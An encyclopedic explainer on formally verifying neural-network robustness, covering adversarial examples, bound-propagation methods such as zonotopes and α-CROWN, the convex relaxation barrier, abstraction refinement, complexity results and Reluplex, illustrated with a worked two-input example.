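# Formal verification of neural network robustness and the ranking of input dimensions

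## What it means to verify that a classifier is robust

Formal verification of neural network robustness uses mathematical proof to establish that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. A verifier is a program that attempts such a proof. It produces a proof, a changed input that alters the answer, or, quite often, neither. The work grew out of an older field in which engineers prove properties of circuits and software. An added difficulty with neural networks is that an input may consist of many thousands of numbers, and a proof has to cover every combination of small changes to them. Many methods therefore rank those numbers by their estimated influence on the output, and use the ranking to choose where to search first, where to divide a proof into cases, or which numbers to keep fixed.

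### Networks and adversarial examples

A neural network classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the colour values of the pixels in an image, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is its answer. Each number in the list is an input dimension. Between input and output lie layers of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. The weights are fixed after training, so one can reason about the network as a very long formula.

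Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that a hardly perceptible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They found these changes by maximising the network's error. The same change could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the same image, so the effect did not depend on one particular training run. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, only one of which the network labels correctly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, reproduce a dashboard photograph in which turning a single pixel green changes the network's answer from a red traffic light to a green one, though they concede that the case is somewhat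 artificial. Current systems that describe images in words have the same weakness. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), a model describes a tank as an ambulance.

The obvious check is to test many inputs for errors, but any test can cover only a small part of the input space. Developers already do something like this when they measure accuracy on labelled data kept out of training, which Smith (2020), in *Formal Verification of the Adversarial Robustness Property of Deep Neural Networks*, likens to non-exhaustive case testing.

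ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is the field's standard example. It originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB to turn sensor readings into advice, and researchers trained 45 small networks that could replace the table in less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its relative heading, and the two speeds), and scores five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work on the system had run 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that this cannot show that the networks are free of faults, because inputs vary continuously and a fault may lie between the simulated cases. Even if 1.5 million points were spread evenly over the five input dimensions, they would cover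 only about 17 values in each.

Images have far more variants to check. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move up or down by up to two steps on the usual 256-step colour scale, the image has up to 5^3072 variants, a number with more than 2,100 digits.

### The perturbation region and the margin

A proof of robustness needs an exact statement of which changes count as small. The perturbation region is the set of changed inputs being checked. It is usually a box, in which each input dimension may move up or down by at most a radius ε, independently of the rest. This limits the L∞ norm of the change, which is the largest amount that any one dimension moves. Among the other norms, L0 counts the dimensions that moved, L1 adds up the sizes of the movements, and L2 is straight-line distance. A change of 0.1 in each of 100 pixels has size 0.1 in L∞, 1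 in L2, 10 in L1 and 100 in L0, so a radius has to be stated together with its norm. Verification work mostly uses L∞, according to the survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022).

The radius matters too. Meng and colleagues warn that a proof for a negligible radius may reveal little about how robust the network is. If the radius is very large, the region contains inputs that differ so much from the original that a different answer is reasonable.

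Given an input x and a radius ε, the network is locally robust at x if every input in the region gets the same class as x:

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, class(x′) = class(x).

An input x′ that breaks this condition is an adversarial example, or in the language of proof a counterexample.

Most verifiers work with a margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The network is robust against that rival if the margin stays above zero on the whole region, and it is locally robust if this holds for every rival. In ACAS Xu the lowest score marks the best advice, so the subtraction is reversed. Using a margin turns a question about classes into a question about how low one number can go.

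### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two classes, whose margin is

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − ReLU(2·x1 − x2) + c,

where c is a constant. The original input is (0, 0) and the radius is 1, so each dimension ranges over [−1, 1] and the region is a square. At the original input both ReLU terms are zero and the margin equals c. For any positive c, then, the network gets the original input right.

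We can find the lowest margin on the square by setting c aside and looking at the two ReLU terms. Each is either on, passing its sum through, or off, giving zero, so there are four cases.

- With both terms on, their difference is (2·x1 + x2) − (2·x1 − x2) = 2·x2. This is never below −2, and it equals −2 when x2 = −1 and x1 is at least 0.5.
- With only ReLU(2·x1 + x2) on, the difference is that term alone, which cannot be negative.
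- With only ReLU(2·x1 − x2) on, the difference is x2 − 2·x1. Since the other term is off, 2·x1 is at most −x2, so the difference is at least 2·x2 and again cannot fall below −2.
- With both off, the difference is zero.

The minimum is therefore −2. It occurs, for example, at (0.5, −1), where the terms are 0 and 2. With c = 2.3, the smallest margin is 0.3, so the network is robust on the square. With c = 1.7, the smallest margin is −0.3, and (0.5, −1) is a counterexample.

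Random testing does poorly even here. With c = 1.7, counterexamples fill about 2.3% of the square, and a test of 100 random points finds none about one time in ten. With c = 1.99, the network is still not robust, but counterexamples fill less than 0.1% of the square, and a test of 1,000 random points usually finds none.

The same formula gives the largest radius at which the network would be safe. For a square of radius r, the minimum of the two terms is −2r, so the margin stays positive as long as r is below c/2, which is 0.85 for c = 1.7 and 1.15 for c = 2.3. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call this limit the maximal safe radius. It is generally too hard to compute exactly on real networks, but queries at different radii can bracket it. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues found a counterexample at radius 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025, so the limit lies between those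 values.

### The answers a verifier can give

A verifier returns "proved", "counterexample" or "unknown". *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a positive guaranteed lower bound on the margin is enough for "proved", so the verifier does not need the exact minimum. With "counterexample", it supplies the input that violates the property, which anyone can check by running the network on it. It returns "unknown" in all other cases, including when it runs out of time.

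In VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, a specification describes a counterexample to the property one hopes to prove. For the example network, the specification would be that x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1 and f is zero or less. According to the organisers' report, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, a property counts as proved when its specification is unsatisfiable. So "unsat" means that no counterexample exists, and "sat" means that the tool found one. The right answer is unsat with c = 2.3 and sat with c = 1.7. The specifications are written in a shared language, for which *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives a precise mathematical meaning, so that every tool works on the same problem.

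How far one can rely on these answers depends on whether the verifier is sound and complete. A sound verifier never returns "proved" when the property is false. A complete verifier, given enough time, always determines whether the property is true or false. On the example with c = 1.7, a sound verifier may return the counterexample or stop without an answer, but it will never return "proved". On the example with c = 2.3, a complete verifier will eventually return "proved", while an incomplete one may stop at "unknown". This happens easily with tools that use over-approximation, which replaces the set of possible outputs with a simpler set that contains all of them and perhaps some impossible ones. The impossible outputs can violate the property even when every possible output satisfies it with a clearance of 0.3. According to Meng and colleagues, an unsound tool can miss violations and an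 incomplete one can raise false alarms.

For safety, soundness matters more than completeness, because a false "proved" may lead to a faulty system being put into service, while an "unknown" causes delays.

A falsifier is a testing method that can find counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, however thoroughly it searches. SobolBox, one of the 2026 competition entries, spreads sample points evenly through the region and then refines the most promising ones. Any violation it finds is as valid as one found by another tool. It also reports "unsat" when the outputs it has computed stay clear of a violation. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developer's description of those answers as high-confidence but unsound.

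### Accuracy and global robustness

Local robustness and accuracy are different properties. A network that gives the same answer to every input is perfectly robust but useless. In practice, the trouble comes from networks that are accurate but not robust. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) describes networks with nearly the same accuracy that differed widely in how often a verifier could prove them robust. Le and Cao trained ten networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Accuracy averaged 99.47%, with a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. They then ran a leading verifier on 100 test images per network at radius 0.007. On average, it proved robustness for 54.3% of the images, with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. These figures may not generalize, since they come from only ten networks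 of one small design, and some of the spread may come from images on which the verifier reached its five-minute limit.

Researchers often combine accuracy and robustness in a single measure called certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at a stated radius. This number depends on the verifier as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues list an image classifier with 83.54% ordinary accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. The verifier timed out on another 6.58% of the test images, so the true share of correct and robust answers could be anywhere from 66% to nearly 73%.

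A local proof also covers only the region around one input. Global robustness requires that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber et al., 2026) explains that no useful classifier can satisfy this, because inputs on either side of a boundary between classes can be arbitrarily close together. Workable definitions therefore exempt low-confidence answers. The paper proposes that two nearby inputs must get the same class only if the network is highly confident about both. For example, if the system rejects answers below 80% confidence, it would be acceptable for a picture to go from "dog" at 95% to "cat" at 60%.

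Even in this weaker form, the proof is much harder because it has to compare two runs of the network over the whole input space. The verifier by Athavale and colleagues handles up to 500 ReLU neurons. The earlier verifier they compare it with handled 15, while local verifiers handle thousands. Most researchers still verify local robustness and accept that a proof about one photograph does not carry over to another.

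### Why the number of dimensions matters

One way to make a proof easier is to cut the input region into smaller boxes and verify each separately. Cutting every dimension in half gives 32 boxes for an ACAS Xu network, which has five input dimensions. VGGNet-16, an image classifier in the same competition, has 150,528 input dimensions, so the number of boxes would have more than 45,000 digits.

A method cannot cut or search along all of those dimensions, so it has to choose among them. A ranking heuristic scores each dimension, usually with a quick estimate of how much it affects the output, but does not guarantee the best order. In the example network, such an estimate can mislead. Moving x1 alone from the original input does not change the margin, because the two ReLU terms cancel, so a rule that tests one dimension at a time would rank x1 last. Yet with x1 held at zero, the margin never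 falls below c − 1, so for c = 1.7 a search that does not vary x1 will never find a counterexample.

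## Bounding a network's outputs by over-approximation

A network's possible outputs on a perturbation region form a set with a complicated shape, because every ReLU neuron that switches between on and off adds a fold to it. Over-approximation replaces this set with a simpler one that contains it. If no point of the simpler set violates the property, no true output does either. This holds however crude the simpler set is, although rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can invalidate the argument. Sampling instead under-approximates the true set, since the sample points cover only part of it.

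A failed proof leaves the network's robustness undecided, because the violation may lie among the outputs that the simplification added. On the example network, the crudest calculation gives a lower bound of c − 3 on the margin, while the true minimum is c − 2. The bound is negative for both c = 2.3 (−0.7) and c = 1.7 (−1.3), but only the network with c = 1.7 has a counterexample. Such methods are sound but incomplete, as defined in the previous section, and *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) classifies even the widely used α-CROWN this way.

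ReLU causes difficulty only for unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others. A neuron that is always on or always off in the region is linear there. Both neurons in the example are unstable, since their sums, z1 = 2·x1 + x2 and z2 = 2·x1 − x2, each range from −3 to 3.

### Intervals

The method that takes the least compute calculates a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, working forward through the layers. In the example, 2·x1 lies between −2 and 2 and x2 between −1 and 1, so each sum lies in [−3, 3] and each ReLU output in [0, 3]. The margin is the first output minus the second, plus 2.3, so it is at least 0 − 3 + 2.3 = −0.7. The whole calculation takes about as much compute as running the network twice.

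The bound is loose because it combines values that never occur together. The second ReLU output reaches 3 only at x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where the first output is 1, not 0. Intervals give the range of each neuron's values but not how those values depend on each other. In a deep network the looseness accumulates, since each layer's bounds are computed from the widened ranges of the layer before.

### Zonotopes and star sets

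A zonotope retains some of those relations. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, define it as the set of all points

centre + β1·g1 + … + βq·gq, with every βi between −1 and 1,

where the fixed vectors g1 to gq are the generators. All neurons share the same coefficients β, so if two neurons depend on the same input, their dependence can cancel when one is subtracted from the other. A weighted sum of a zonotope is again a zonotope, with no loss. At an unstable ReLU neuron, the method encloses the function between two parallel lines and adds a new coefficient for the gap.

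In the example, set x1 = β1 and x2 = β2. On [−3, 3] the ReLU function lies between the lines 0.5·z and 0.5·z + 1.5, so the two outputs become

- y1 = β1 + 0.5·β2 + 0.75 + 0.75·β3
- y2 = β1 − 0.5·β2 + 0.75 + 0.75·β4

Subtracting cancels β1 and leaves a margin of β2 + 0.75·β3 − 0.75·β4 + 2.3, whose minimum is 2.3 − 2.5 = −0.2. This bound is tighter than the one from intervals, but it is still negative, so it does not prove robustness. The operations are matrix multiplications, which suit graphics processors (GPUs), but each unstable neuron adds a generator to carry through the later layers.

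The parallel lines allow impossible values. At z = −3, the lower line lets a ReLU output be −1.5, although ReLU is never negative. A star set can exclude such values because it has a centre and generators, like a zonotope, but also linear constraints on the generators' coefficients. Koller and colleagues define sets of this form as constrained zonotopes and point out that they can represent any convex polytope, whereas a plain zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. However, finding a neuron's range now requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. A plain zonotope needs only a sum of absolute values. In the example, the extra constraints do not tighten the bound, which stays at −0.2.

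The output set and the input set share coefficients, so a condition on the output also translates into a condition on the input. This is the main idea of the paper by Koller and colleagues. In the example, the zonotope shows that the margin is at least x2 + 0.8, so any counterexample must have x2 ≤ −0.8. The verifier can discard the rest of the square and repeat the analysis on the remaining strip. The sums have narrower ranges there, [−3, 1.2] and [−1.2, 3], and this second pass shows that a counterexample also needs x1 to be at least about 0.52. In the small corner that is left, both neurons are always on and the margin is exactly 2·x2 + 2.3. Its minimum is 0.3, so three quick passes prove the property. Harder problems do not shrink this easily, so Koller and colleagues embed the refinement in branch and bound, which divides a problem into cases.

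### Linear bounds

DeepPoly and CROWN are closely related methods that bound each neuron by linear functions of the neurons before it. For each neuron, DeepPoly stores a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound, and two numbers that give its range (Singh, Ganvir and colleagues, 2019, *Beyond the Single Neuron Convex Barrier for Neural Network Certification*). Bound propagation then works backwards from the output. At each ReLU neuron, it substitutes the linear lower bound where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the linear upper bound where it is negative. It then replaces the sums with their definitions and continues until only the inputs remain.

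For an unstable neuron with range [l, u], the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u). Here that is 0.5·z + 1.5. The lower line can be α·z for any slope α from 0 to 1, as all of these lie on or below ReLU. In the example, the first ReLU term has a positive coefficient and the second a negative one, so the margin is at least

α·(2·x1 + x2) − 0.5·(2·x1 − x2) − 1.5 + 2.3 = (2α − 1)·x1 + (α + 0.5)·x2 + 0.8.

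A linear function on a box takes its minimum at a corner, which gives the lower bound 0.8 − |2α − 1| − (α + 0.5). This equals −0.7 at α = 0, −0.2 at α = 0.5, and −1.7 at α = 1. The last is looser than the interval bound by 1.

The choice of slope therefore matters. DeepPoly sets α = 0 if the range reaches at least as far below zero as above it, and α = 1 otherwise (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*). This minimises the area between the two lines. In the example the range is symmetric, so DeepPoly picks α = 0 and does no better than intervals. The zonotope did better only because its parallel lines fix the slope at 0.5, which happens to be the right slope for this example. In general, being able to choose the slope helps, and DeepPoly and CROWN can prove more than methods with parallel lines.

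According to Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a backward pass takes about as long as the pass that computes a gradient in training, and it gives much tighter bounds than intervals because it preserves the linear dependencies between neurons. However, the lines depend on the range of every unstable neuron. The tightest simple way to get those ranges is to treat each hidden neuron as an output and run the same procedure on the part of the network before it, so a deep network needs many passes.

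### Optimising the slopes

Every slope α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. α-CROWN, described in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), does this. In the example, the bound equals α − 0.7 for α up to 0.5 and 1.3 − 3α beyond that. Gradient steps from α = 0 raise the slope until the search settles at 0.5, where the bound reaches its maximum of −0.2. In a real network each unstable neuron has its own slope, and the search adjusts all of them together, clipping any that leave the range from 0 to 1. The search can stop at any point and the bound will still be sound, because a poor slope only makes it looser.

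A linear program can use both lower lines, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, along with the upper line. Together they enclose the graph of ReLU in a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that no convex relaxation can be tighter if only the neuron's range is known. For fixed ranges, the best slopes give the same bound as this linear program. Xu and colleagues found that the search for slopes can give a tighter bound, because the slopes in early layers also tighten the ranges of later neurons, which the linear program treats as fixed. They also report that the search on a GPU is one to two orders of magnitude faster than solving the linear program.

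None of this improves the bound in the example. The network has only one hidden layer, so there are no later ranges to tighten, and the linear program with both triangles also returns −0.2. Its minimum lies at (0.5, −1), where the second ReLU outputs 2 but the triangle allows 2.5. That excess of 0.5 accounts for the whole gap between the bound and the true minimum of 0.3.

### The convex relaxation barrier

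Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) showed in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limit is general. They placed the existing methods based on linear programs, including zonotopes, CROWN and DeepPoly, in a single framework. No method in this framework can give tighter bounds than the linear program that uses the best convex enclosure of each neuron and the tightest ranges that such enclosures yield. The same limit applies to methods that use the dual problem, a standard restatement of an optimisation problem used to get bounds from it.

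Salman and colleagues computed the theoretical limit, which might not matter if fast methods were still far below it. They solved a separate linear program for each bound on every hidden neuron, using a cluster of 1,000 machines and more than 22 years of processor time. One network, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, was trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, with adversarial examples included in its training. At radius 0.1, a fast method left 71.3% of the test digits without a proof. The optimal linear programs reduced this to 61.6%, and an exact solver with a time limit of an hour per digit reduced it to 34.4%. At least 27% of the digits were therefore robust, but no method subject to the limit could prove it.

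The same gap appears in the radius that a method can certify. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary or adversarial training, the smallest radii at which an attack succeeded were 1.5 to 5 times the certified radii. Part of that gap may come from the attack, which can miss counterexamples, and the comparison used only ten images for each dataset. In the example network with c = 2.3, the best slopes certify any radius below 0.92, while the true limit is 1.15.

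Training can narrow this gap considerably. For a network of the same size trained directly to minimise errors under a relaxation, the optimal programs left 17.2% without a proof at radius 0.1, while the true figure was 14.5%. Salman and colleagues also point to work in which even interval bounds, which are loose on ordinary networks, gave state-of-the-art results on networks trained to suit them. The barrier is therefore mostly a problem when a network must be verified without retraining.

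Rewriting the network does not always make the triangle relaxation exact. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, cite a proof that the triangle relaxation cannot give exact bounds for any ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) finds no such fundamental limit for functions of a single input. When those functions are convex, the triangle relaxation gives exact bounds for exponentially more networks than DeepPoly's looser linear bounds do.

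### Treating several neurons together

The triangle for one neuron doesn't account for the values of the other neurons. In the example, z1 − z2 = 2·x2, which is never below −2. ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers and never reverses their order, so y1 − y2 ≥ −2. Adding this constraint raises the bound to 2.3 − 2 = 0.3, the exact minimum, and proves the property, which no constraint on y1 alone or y2 alone could do.

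A multi-neuron relaxation finds constraints of this kind automatically. The k-ReLU method of Singh and colleagues divides the unstable neurons of a layer into groups of k. For each group, it first bounds sums and differences of the neurons' inputs, as with z1 − z2 above. It then considers all 2^k combinations of on and off and computes the smallest convex set that contains them all. Singh and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier with nine layers of 200 neurons, at radius 0.015. Treating neurons singly gave a box around the possible outputs with a volume of about 4.5·10^14. Groups of two reduced the volume to 5.1·10^7 and groups of three to 3.0·10^5. The bounds did tighten, but volume exaggerates the improvement because modest reductions in each of the ten output dimensions multiply together. The amount of computation grows exponentially with k, so the method computes groups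 of two or three exactly and approximates larger ones by combining smaller groups.

A verifier can also pass the barrier one neuron at a time. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues noticed that the triangle describes a neuron's output in terms of its weighted sum, and so discards the separate inputs to that sum. They derived the tightest convex enclosure in terms of those inputs. For the second neuron of the example, it includes the bound y2 ≤ 1.5·x1 + 1.5. This holds at all four corners of the square, and since ReLU(2·x1 − x2) is convex, it holds everywhere between them. Combined with the lower line 0.75·z1 for the first neuron, it gives a margin of at least 0.75·x2 + 0.8, whose minimum of 0.05 is just enough for a proof. The enclosure can have exponentially many inequalities, but a verifier can find the most useful one in time proportional to the number of inputs, without listing them all. With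 these inequalities, their fast propagation method verified more cases than the best possible method limited by the barrier.

| Method on the example network | Lower bound for c = 2.3 | Proves robustness when c is above |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.7 | 3 |
| DeepPoly's slope rule | −0.7 | 3 |
| Zonotope | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| α-CROWN, or triangles in a linear program | −0.2 | 2.5 |
| One neuron in terms of its inputs | 0.05 | 2.25 |
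| Both neurons together | 0.3 | 2 (exact) |

Joint constraints for every neuron of a large network take a lot of computation, and most of them contribute little. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, therefore generate them for only two or three neurons in one layer at a time and use ordinary linear bounds for the rest. Two neurons need 4 joint constraints, three need 20, and four would need 72. To choose the neurons, they adapt a heuristic that verifiers already use to decide where to split a problem into cases. They reason that a neuron worth splitting has loose single-neuron bounds. The heuristic scores each unstable neuron by estimating how widely the output could still vary once that neuron is fixed on or off. It then selects the layer with the highest total score and the top-scoring neurons in that layer.

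Shmuel and Katz built this into the verifier Marabou and ran 344 robustness queries on digit classifiers, with a limit of just under four hours each. Marabou solved 202 queries with DeepPoly bounds and 301 with partial joint constraints, and the average time per solved query fell from 751 to 619 seconds. A version that generated joint constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, because it spent most of its time computing them. Partial constraints raised the count from 33 to 98 out of 100 on a network with eight layers of 100 neurons, but easy queries often ran faster without them. On one small network, the version with constraints for nearly all neurons did best, solving all 36 queries against 29. Shmuel and Katz built that version as a stand-in for full multi-neuron methods, so its low total is weaker evidence about the specialised tools that others have built.

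Mao and colleagues proved that convex methods remain incomplete even if they group neurons, because some error remains even with the smallest convex set around all the neurons of a layer together. In their example, two inputs between −1 and 1 pass through a layer whose outputs (u1, u2) can be (2, 0) or (0, 2), but never (1, 1). Any convex set containing the first two points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|, which has a minimum of 1 over the layer's true outputs but is 0 at the midpoint. The relaxation therefore returns a lower bound of 0 or less. In other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large, and considering any fixed number of layers jointly does not remove it.

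Mao and colleagues give two remedies. One is to add a polynomial number of ReLU neurons that leave the network's function unchanged but carry extra information forward. The other is to cut the input region into convex pieces and bound each separately, as complete verifiers do. Multi-neuron methods provably need fewer pieces than single-neuron methods.

Most of these methods assume that the perturbation region is a box. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the L2 norm, where the region is a ball, and separates two sources of looseness. Functional loss comes from the lines that replace ReLU, and geometric loss comes from the simple set on which those lines have to hold. α-CROWN has no functional loss on its box of neuron ranges, but the box can be far too large. Even in the example, the pairs (z1, z2) that occur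 fill only 44% of it. The corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, which is about 55 times for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

Semidefinite programs, a more expressive kind of convex optimisation, handle ball-shaped input regions well but become impractical above roughly 10,000 neurons. Chiu and colleagues keep the structure of bound propagation but replace the expensive semidefinite condition with a simpler one that implies it, so the lines need to hold only for weighted sums that the previous layer's enclosure can produce. On five image classifiers that were not specially trained to limit their sensitivity, verified accuracy rose by 17% to 57.5% over earlier methods.

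### Simplifying the network itself

All the methods so far keep the network and enlarge the set of values that passes through it. Another approach is to replace the network with a smaller one that over-approximates its output. Suppose the goal is to show that an output stays below a threshold. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) describes how to merge neurons so that the smaller network's output is at least as high as the original's on every input. If the smaller network's output stays below the threshold, so does the original's. The smaller network is an ordinary network, so any verifier can check it, including one that uses the bounds above.

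Merging works only for neurons that affect the output in the same direction. A preliminary step therefore sorts the hidden neurons by whether increasing their value raises or lowers the output. If a neuron has both effects, *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) splits it into copies that each have only one, which changes the network's architecture but not the function it computes. Merging pairs from the same layer and category then usually makes the network much smaller. The two neurons in the example network can't be merged, because one raises the margin and the other lowers it.

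In another example, two neurons, ReLU(2·h1 − h2) and ReLU(h1 + h2), both raise an output. Each has outgoing weight 1, and h1 and h2 are values between 0 and 1 from an earlier layer. The merged neuron takes the larger of each pair of incoming weights and the sum of the outgoing ones, which gives 2·ReLU(2·h1 + h2). Because h1 and h2 are never negative, this is at least as large as the original sum. Its maximum is 6, whereas the original never exceeds 3. If the threshold is 7, a verifier can prove the property using the merged network. If the threshold is 5, the verifier finds a violation at h1 = h2 = 1, where the merged network outputs 6. The original network outputs 3 for the same values, so the counterexample is spurious and results from the merging.

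The method uses a spurious counterexample to find where the merging was too coarse, splits some of the merged neurons, and tries again. This loop is called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, and engineers used it to verify other systems before applying it to neural networks. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) runs the counterexample through the original and merged networks, finds the connection whose contribution the merging changed most, and restores the neuron at the end of that connection. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022) adds an operation that removes a neuron. To keep the network small, it undoes only the simplifications whose reversal recovers the most accuracy on the counterexample at each step.

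In the worst case the loop restores the original network, so with a complete verifier inside it always reaches an answer, but then all the earlier rounds were wasted. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) observes that the scheme is useful only if it reaches a conclusion before that point. The scheme suits properties that hold by a wide margin, which a crude network is enough to prove, and networks with a real violation that remains after merging. A property that holds only barely, like the one in the example network with c just above 2, needs nearly all the detail that merging removes.

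## Complete methods and their cost

A complete verifier always finds a proof or a counterexample eventually, but the definition of completeness sets no limit on how long that takes. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one and settles only some queries. Raising the limit lets it settle more of them, whereas more time does not tighten a bound that has reached the convex relaxation barrier.

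### Why exact answers take so long

Once every ReLU neuron has a fixed state, on or off, the network is a single linear function. A linear program can then find the exact minimum margin over the part of the region where that pattern of states occurs. The number of patterns makes this difficult. Only unstable neurons can take both states, so n of them allow up to 2^n patterns. The example network has two unstable neurons and four patterns, few enough to work through by hand. If all 300 neurons of an ACAS Xu network were unstable, there could be up to 2^300 patterns, a number with 91 digits.

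A better algorithm might avoid checking the patterns one by one, but probably not on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. An algorithm that always solved it in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, could be adapted to solve thousands of other problems in polynomial time, and nobody has found a way to do that for any of them.

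The proof is a reduction from Boolean satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. It turns the formula into a network that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a solution. A compact version uses one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, with 1 standing for true. For the clause "a or b or not c", the neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 when a and b are 0 and c is 1, the only assignment that makes the clause false, and 0 for the other seven. The network has one such neuron per clause. Inputs can also take values such as 0.5, so for each variable the network adds a term like ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The output sums the clause neurons and these terms, so it is never negative, and it reaches zero only when every input is 0 or 1 and every clause is true. A verifier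 that can decide whether the output stays above zero can therefore decide whether the formula has a solution.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) proved in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that verification is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, for any input region that contains an open set, which includes every box of positive size. Their reduction starts from a graph whose edges have positive or negative weights. The network has one input per node and adds up weight × |xi − xj| over all edges, using two ReLU neurons for each absolute value. If every input is 0 or 1, the output is the total weight of the edges between nodes set to 0 and nodes set to 1. The output can be positive exactly when some division of the nodes into two groups gives a positive total, and deciding whether such a division exists is NP-complete.

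### Networks with few inputs

These reductions need one input for every variable or node, so they do not rule out fast verification of networks with few inputs. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line. Three hundred lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, so a single hidden layer of 300 neurons has at most 45,151 patterns of on and off neurons. With d inputs, n neurons produce on the order of n^d regions. Inside each region, the next layer's sums are again linear functions of the input, so that layer's neurons divide the region further in the same way.

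Froese, Grillo and colleagues (*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, 2025) give an algorithm that lists the network's linear regions layer by layer and solves a linear program in each. For input dimension d and h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, it takes time n^(h·d) multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the problem, which is polynomial overall if d and h are fixed.

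The number of inputs, d, is still in the exponent, however. Froese and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, no algorithm can confine d to a separate factor, however large, while keeping the power of n fixed, even for one hidden layer. Their reduction starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected nodes in a graph, one of each of k colours. It needs only k inputs, because the value of each input selects a node of one colour. The construction assigns numbers to the nodes so that no two pairs have the same sum, which allows the network to detect an edge from the sum of two inputs. If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true (roughly, that satisfiability needs exponential time), the exponent has to grow in proportion to d, and listing the regions is essentially the best possible method.

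Having few inputs therefore helps most when the network is also shallow. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs and six hidden layers with 50 neurons each, so n^(h·d) is 50^30, a number with 51 digits. With unlimited depth, the problem is NP-hard even for a single input. Letting fewer dimensions vary would lower the count, since a dimension held constant does not count towards d. With only two of the five ACAS Xu inputs free, the figure falls to 50^12. These are worst-case counts, and the early complete verifiers showed that actual searches can be far smaller.

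### Reluplex and mixed-integer programming

Reluplex, developed by Katz and colleagues, extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex gives every variable a provisional value and repairs violated constraints one at a time. Reluplex uses two variables for each neuron, its weighted sum and its output, and allows their values to temporarily violate the ReLU relation between them.

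Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input v between 0 and 1 and adds up ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). The query is whether the output can lie between 0.5 and 1. Reluplex starts with every value at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. To balance the equations, it also sets the first neuron's output to 0.5, but that neuron's sum is still 0. It repairs this mismatch by raising the sum to 0.5, which moves the input to 0.5 and the second neuron's sum to −0.5. The second neuron's output is already 0, as it should be, so the search ends with a valid answer without splitting any neuron into "on" and "off" cases.

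Reluplex splits a neuron if repeated repairs don't resolve it. Katz and colleagues set the threshold at five repairs. The tighter bounds after each split may show that other neurons are now stable, and splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to make all the others stable.

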